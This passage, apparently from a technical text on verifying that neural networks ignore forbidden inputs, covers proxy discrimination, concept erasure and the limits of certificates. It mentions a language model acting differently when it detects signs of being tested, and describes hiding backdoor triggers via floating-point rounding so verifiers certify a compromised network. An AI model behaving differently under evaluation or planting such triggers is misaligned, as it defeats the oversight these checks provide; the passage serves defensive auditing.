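Brau and colleagues give the exact comparison. If L is the constant for all the scores together, with distances measured in a straight line, the decision cannot change as long as the input moves by less than

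(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

The √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. For a forbidden input s with a range of width w, L only needs to cover changes in s, and the decision is safe if the gap exceeds √2 × L × w.

Bounding the gap directly can give a much tighter result than bounding the scores separately. If age adds the same amount to the scores for "approve" and "refuse", both scores may change a lot while the gap between them stays the same. An auditor should therefore subtract one score from the other before computing the derivative, so that shared effects can cancel.

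Urban and colleagues' credit network approves a request for 0.9 by 0.17 points at age 0 and refuses it by 0.70 points at age 1. Age therefore moves the gap between the approval and refusal scores by 0.87 points, so no sound bound for the whole age range can be below 0.87. Even an exact bound can't rule out a change in this applicant's decision, but it would do so for any applicant whose gap was larger than the bound.

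The sign of the derivative can prove that an input doesn't affect a decision, even when a bound on the derivative's size is too loose to prove it. Suppose Network B triggers an alarm when its output is above 0.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Knowing that the output changes by at most 10 doesn't help, because that bound is too large. But the derivative lies between 0 and 10, so raising s never lowers the output. This proves that s cannot affect the alarm if a is above 0.5. If a is at most 0.5, s can switch the alarm, so no sound method could certify those cases.

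A lender could apply this test to each decision as it is made. It would compute the bound once for each trained network and get the gap from an ordinary run. A gap larger than the bound proves that a different age would not have changed the decision. Otherwise, the lender can send the case to a solver, which may still find a proof for that applicant.

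## What a certificate of non-use leaves out

Suppose a lender has proved that, for every possible application, changing the race input does not change its credit network's output. The proof covers only that input, and only the network as a mathematical function. Race can still affect who gets a loan if a permitted input carries the same information, or if the deployed software differs from the function in the proof.

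### Proxies

A bank can get a certificate of non-use for race by leaving race out of the data. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, imagine a bank that makes loan decisions by postcode instead. Two postcodes, w₁ and w₂, are mainly white, and two others, b₁ and b₂, are mainly Black. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that each postcode is entirely white or entirely Black, that all four are equally common, and that half the people in each are keen to borrow.

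| Who gets an offer | Do offers differ by race? | Does the rule work out race on the way? |
|---|---|---|
| everyone in w₁ and w₂ | yes | yes |
| everyone in w₁ and b₁ | no | no |
| keen people in w₁ and w₂, uninterested people in b₁ and b₂ | no | yes |

None of the three rules reads race, so all three satisfy exact non-interference for it. The third rule also passes a comparison of offer rates, although its offers to Black applicants go to people who will probably decline them.

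To separate the second rule from the other two, Datta and colleagues look inside the program. A program has proxy use of a protected attribute Z if some intermediate result U is both associated with Z and influential on the output. They measure association by

1 − (H(U|Z) + H(Z|U)) / H(U, Z),

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits, and H(U|Z) is the uncertainty about U that remains once Z is known. The score is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when U takes its value from another randomly chosen person. In the third rule, U is the test "is the postcode w₁ or w₂?". Its association with race is 1 and its influence is 0.5.

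The association has to run both ways because enough inputs taken together will predict almost any attribute, so a one-way test would flag nearly every trained model. A two-way test can still give false positives. A full postcode carries two bits here and race carries one, so their association is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. An auditor who set the threshold at 0.5 or lower would flag the second rule, which is harmless.

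Whether a program has proxy use depends on how it is written. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) proves that no definition based only on the function computed can meet four reasonable requirements at once. For example, suppose a program outputs 1 when a person's race differs from the main race of their postcode. Race affects the output, so the program should count as using race. In a fully segregated town, postcode predicts race perfectly, so replacing race with that prediction shouldn't change the verdict. But the program then compares the postcode's main race with itself and always outputs 0, so it can't count as using race. Datta and colleagues avoid this contradiction by examining the program's text. As with structural slices, two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different verdicts.

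Their algorithm lists the expressions in a model and scores each for association and influence. They trained a decision tree on census records of about 48,000 people to predict income, leaving out gender. The first test in the tree was on relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". In a second experiment, with marital status as the forbidden attribute, they deleted relationship status and retrained. The new tree contained another proxy, a combination of age, sex and capital losses, with association and influence both 0.1. They also planted a tree that predicts alcohol use inside one that predicts students' grades, and the algorithm found it wherever they put it.

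This method works on decision trees, random forests, linear models and rule lists. Datta and colleagues considered deep networks too large for it. It can also miss a proxy spread over many expressions that are each weak, and a dense network could easily contain such a proxy.

In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) search for proxies spread across several inputs. For a model β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, a candidate proxy is any sum α₁β₁x₁ + … + αₙβₙxₙ with every α between 0 and 1. They trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, none of which measured race directly. The input most closely tied to racial composition had a squared correlation of 0.73 with it. A combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85, so deleting that one input would not have removed the problem.

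The faster search is sound, so if it finds no linear proxy above the chosen thresholds, there is none. This certificate depends on the population as well as the model. If people move house, a harmless input can become a proxy without any change to the weights.

### When a correlated input is legitimate

A ban on every proxy would rule out inputs that a decision plainly needs. In the model of students' grades, short study time was a proxy for drinking, but it is also relevant to grades. In a model for advertising credit cards, income was a proxy for health, the forbidden attribute. Datta and colleagues leave these cases to a human judge, and their algorithm only shows the judge which part of the model to look at.

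Yeom and colleagues let the user declare one input exempt. They excuse a proxy if removing the exempt input stops it from being a proxy, and if its association with the protected attribute is not much stronger than the exempt input's own. They tried this on a linear imitation of a model that Chicago police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. With gang membership exempt, no remaining component had an association with race of 0.033 or more. The method does not test whether an exemption is justified, and many people would dispute exempting gang membership.

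Lawyers disagree about what counts as a proxy. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) reports that Prince and Schwarcz count a feature as a proxy only if its predictive power comes from its link with the protected characteristic. On this view, a postcode that predicts repayment only because it reveals race is a proxy, but one that merely happens to correlate with race is not, though it may still cause indirect discrimination. An auditor applying this test has to know why the postcode predicts repayment, and no analysis of the network's weights can show that.

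### Concepts without an input

Sometimes a network must ignore something that isn't itself an input. A camera system may have to judge whether a driver is awake without using the driver's identity, which no single pixel encodes. A language model may have to behave the same way whether or not a prompt contains signs that someone is testing it. An auditor could forbid dependence on the phrase "this is an evaluation", but the model might still respond to other signs, such as an invented company name or suspiciously tidy data.

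Non-interference compares pairs of inputs that agree on everything permitted. With no coordinate for the concept, somebody has to specify the pairs in another way. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second network for this kind of task. Nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels, so they train a network g to recognise one and then verify the driving network f against the rule

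if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

An ordinary verifier can check this rule because the rule only relates the outputs of two networks. But the proof is only as good as g. If g misses a faded sign, the rule doesn't constrain f on that input. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two don't make the same mistakes.

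A generator would work better for identity. Suppose a network G(c, z) generates a face from an identity code c and a code z for everything else, such as pose, lighting and whether the eyes are open. In the combined network f(G(c, z)), identity is an ordinary forbidden input, so a two-copy check applies directly. The certificate would cover only the faces that G can generate, and it would assume that changing c changes only the identity.

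### An internal direction as the forbidden variable

Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's internal activity. We can divide the network into an encoder E, which turns the input into a vector e, and a remainder D, which turns e into the output. If u is a direction of length 1, then t = u·e measures how far e points along it. The number t is a variable in the program, so it can serve as the forbidden input of D. A simple edit removes it:

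e′ = e − (t − b)u, where b is a constant.

For every input, u·e′ equals b, so D cannot depend on t as long as every path from the input to the output passes through the edited layer. This guarantee is exact and needs no solver.

But it concerns t, and the auditor cares about the concept. Connecting the two would require a proof that for every pair of inputs x and x′ that differ only in the concept, E(x) − E(x′) is a multiple of u. The edited vectors would then be identical, and so would the outputs. An approximate version would also be useful. If the edited vectors can differ by at most 0.01 and D has a Lipschitz constant of 10, the concept can change the output by at most 0.1. Either proof requires a definition of the pairs, so an auditor who has found a direction still needs a specification or a generator.

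Existing guarantees for erasing concepts are much weaker than this. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest linear edit that stops every linear classifier from detecting a concept. It proves that linear classifiers fail exactly when the average vector is the same with and without the concept. But the rest of a network is not linear, so it may still detect the concept. Suppose an internal value v is 0 when the concept is absent, and −1 or 1 with equal probability when it is present. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier can do no better than guess. Yet ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v) is 0 when the concept is absent and 1 when it is present, so two units recover it perfectly.

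*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) studies a simple classifier trained on vectors from which a concept has been erased. Under certain assumptions, the classifier's answer cannot reveal the concept if only two answers are possible. The paper urges extreme care outside this case, even with the same kind of classifier.

Erasure can also fail among people who are alike in other respects. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study chest X-rays that hospitals share as vectors, so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The vectors should not reveal whether the patient has a chest tube. Suppose 80 per cent of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, against 20 per cent of patients without one, and let one value in the vector be

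v = 3 × tube − 5 × collapse.

The average of v is −1 both for patients with a tube (3 − 4) and for patients without one, so the LEACE condition holds. But among patients with a collapsed lung, v is −2 for those with a tube and −5 for those without, so v always shows whether these patients have a tube.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. When the task and the sensitive attribute are associated, no edit can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping any linear signal for the task. In their X-ray data, tube status was still detectable after erasure among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who used the erased vectors alone did worse than one who knew only the diagnosis, a result that might suggest the erasure had worked. LEACE guarantees equal averages only on the data used to fit it.

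The experimental evidence for such edits is better than the theory would suggest. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to choose job candidates from CVs. When the prompt included details of a real company, four open models favoured Black candidates, with racial gaps in interview rates of up to 11 percentage points, despite instructions not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then fixed the models' race and gender directions at a neutral value in every layer. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5.

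The edit worked even when the CVs gave no name and the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni group, such as the one for Morehouse College, where most students are Black. The directions came from a separate set of artificial examples, so they seem to capture something fairly general about race. But some gaps remained. These may be due partly to sampling noise and partly to information about race that reached the decision along other directions, which this kind of experiment cannot rule out.

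### The domain of the proof

Every certificate applies to a specified input domain. Many verification results cover small boxes around test points, and these local proofs can show very little about whether the network uses an input overall. Suppose a network approves everyone whose forbidden input s is below 0.5 and refuses everyone else. If a verifier lets s vary by 0.01 in each direction, every test point whose s is more than 0.01 away from 0.5 passes, although s alone determines the decision.

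Tolerances make this worse. If the output is a + 0.5s, moving s across a box of width 0.02 changes the output by 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.01, the network passes the local check at every point in the domain, yet moving s from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0.5. A local proof helps show non-interference only if each box covers the whole range of s, as Libra's regions do.

Boxes that are small in the permitted inputs also cover very little of the input space. If a network has 20 inputs between 0 and 1, a thousand boxes of width 0.02 cover at most about 10⁻³¹ of that space.

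A proof over one large box can still exclude a rare trigger. Network B outputs a + 10·ReLU(s − 0.9), which does not depend on s when s is at most 0.9, so a proof over that range validly certifies exact non-interference. If s comes from a sensor that exceeds 0.9 once in 10,000 readings, a system that makes 50,000 decisions a day will leave the certified domain about five times a day.

If an engineer adds a guard that refuses to answer when s is above 0.9, whether the system answers depends on s, which is the kind of influence the certificate was supposed to exclude. Replacing any s above 0.9 with 0.9 avoids this, and the output is then a for every s. Guards on permitted inputs don't create this problem. If a proof covers only loans under €10,000, the lender can send larger requests to a person, and the applicant's age doesn't affect which requests are sent.

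Global proofs have the opposite weakness. Xie and colleagues point out that the counterexamples to global properties are often inputs that would never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Most people want a proof that covers realistic inputs, but nobody can write that set down as a formula. A specification network could stand in for the formula, but the proof would then not cover any unusual input that the network wrongly rejected, including one chosen by an attacker.

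### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round after each operation. Jia and Rinard (2020) exploit this difference in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They took an ordinary trained network that a complete verifier had declared robust around certain inputs, and efficiently found nearby inputs that proved the verifier wrong. They also designed a network whose structure and weights made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. They conclude that a verifier must model rounding accurately, or at least allow for it conservatively, in the network and in the verifier's own calculations.

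Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that careful rounding inside the verifier is not enough. Even a verifier that bounds the exact result correctly may fail to bound what the deployed network computes, because that also depends on the computer's precision and on the order in which it adds numbers. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so

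c = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

comes out as 0 when added from left to right. The exact answer is 1, and so is the answer in the 64-bit format.

A malicious designer could use this against a certificate of non-use. Consider a network that computes c in one unit and outputs

a + ReLU(s − c),

with s between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic c is 1, the ReLU is always off, and the output is a. A 64-bit verifier would correctly prove that the output ignores s. On 32-bit hardware c is 0, and the network outputs a + s.

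Szász and colleagues hid triggers of this sort in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network normally classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly, but only 0.11 per cent when a trigger fired. One trigger responded to the order in which numbers were added. On the same graphics processor with the same software, accuracy was 0.11 per cent when the network processed one image at a time and 98.11 per cent when it processed ten together.

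They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the altered networks. All ten configurations caught the easiest of three order-based triggers, and four caught the second. None caught the hardest one or the trigger based on precision. The hardest trigger did not fire in any of the eight environments they tried, so it is a weaker demonstration than the others, but a sound verifier should still have accounted for it.

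These are deliberate attacks. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes outputs very slightly, and a certificate with a tolerance can leave room for that. There are several remedies for cases that need more:

- Fix the hardware, precision and order of addition, and make the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis is then sound for the deployed network. They suspect that finding the worst possible order, when the order is unknown, is NP-hard.
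- Use fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit.
- Allow for every order at once with a looser bound. Standard limits on the rounding error of a sum hold whatever the order, and they grow with the size of the numbers added. For c above, the limit is about 4, which would expose the trigger. Such bounds may be too loose for large layers.
- Test every input on the deployed system, after making the number of inputs finite.

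For the last remedy, Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, retrained networks for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance task and rounded each of the five inputs to a fixed list of values, which gives 860,672 possible inputs. Running the larger network on all of them took 0.87 seconds, while an existing verifier needed 171 seconds to check a single safety property. Rounding the inputs added about 2 per cent to the network's running time, and its action matched that of the table it was trained to imitate in 98.5 per cent of cases.

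The same list would also show whether non-interference holds. If the aircraft's own speed, which has four possible values, were forbidden, an auditor would sort the results into 215,168 groups of four, differing only in speed, and check that the results within each group were the same. The check would be exact, but it should use the same batch size as the deployed system, since Szász and colleagues found that batch size can change the results. It is also feasible only with few inputs, because 20 inputs of ten values each would produce 10²⁰ cases.

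### Re-entry through the surrounding system

A network is usually one step in a longer program. If earlier software g prepares its inputs from the permitted data p and the forbidden data s, the system computes N(g(p, s)). A proof that N ignores its age input does not constrain what g does with age. Suppose some applicants leave their income blank, and g fills in the average for their age group, say €24,000 at age 25 and €38,000 at age 55. Two such applicants who differ only in age can then get different scores, even though N ignores its age input.

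Language models make such steps harder to inspect. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) tested models that summarise CVs for recruiters, changing only the signs of a candidate's race or gender. Changing gender made almost no difference. Changing race produced significant differences in 16.8 per cent of the statistical tests on Mixtral 8x7B's summaries, but none in those on Command-R's. A scoring network given only summaries that differ in this way could make no use of race itself and still pass on the differences.

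A search step can matter even more, because the scoring network never sees the candidates the search leaves out. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, found that changing race altered the model's summaries in only about 1 per cent of cases. Citing Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant, it adds that retrieval, the step that finds candidates, has the largest effect on fairness in a hiring system.

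Stored data can reintroduce a forbidden value long after the system has deleted it. Suppose a bank replaces a model that used age with one that provably ignores it, but the new model reads each customer's current credit limit. The old model set those limits, so age still affects the new decisions. An assistant's notes from earlier conversations can also reintroduce age, as can a tool that looks up a customer and returns "retired". Information-flow labels would track age through these steps, but they would also raise many false alarms.

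To rule out all these routes, the proof has to start from the raw record and include everything the system stores or looks up. Self-composition can do this for ordinary code. A language model that writes summaries is far too large for current verifiers, so the practical choice is to withhold the forbidden value from it. That works for a field marked "age", but a CV usually also gives the year the applicant left school, which indicates their approximate age.
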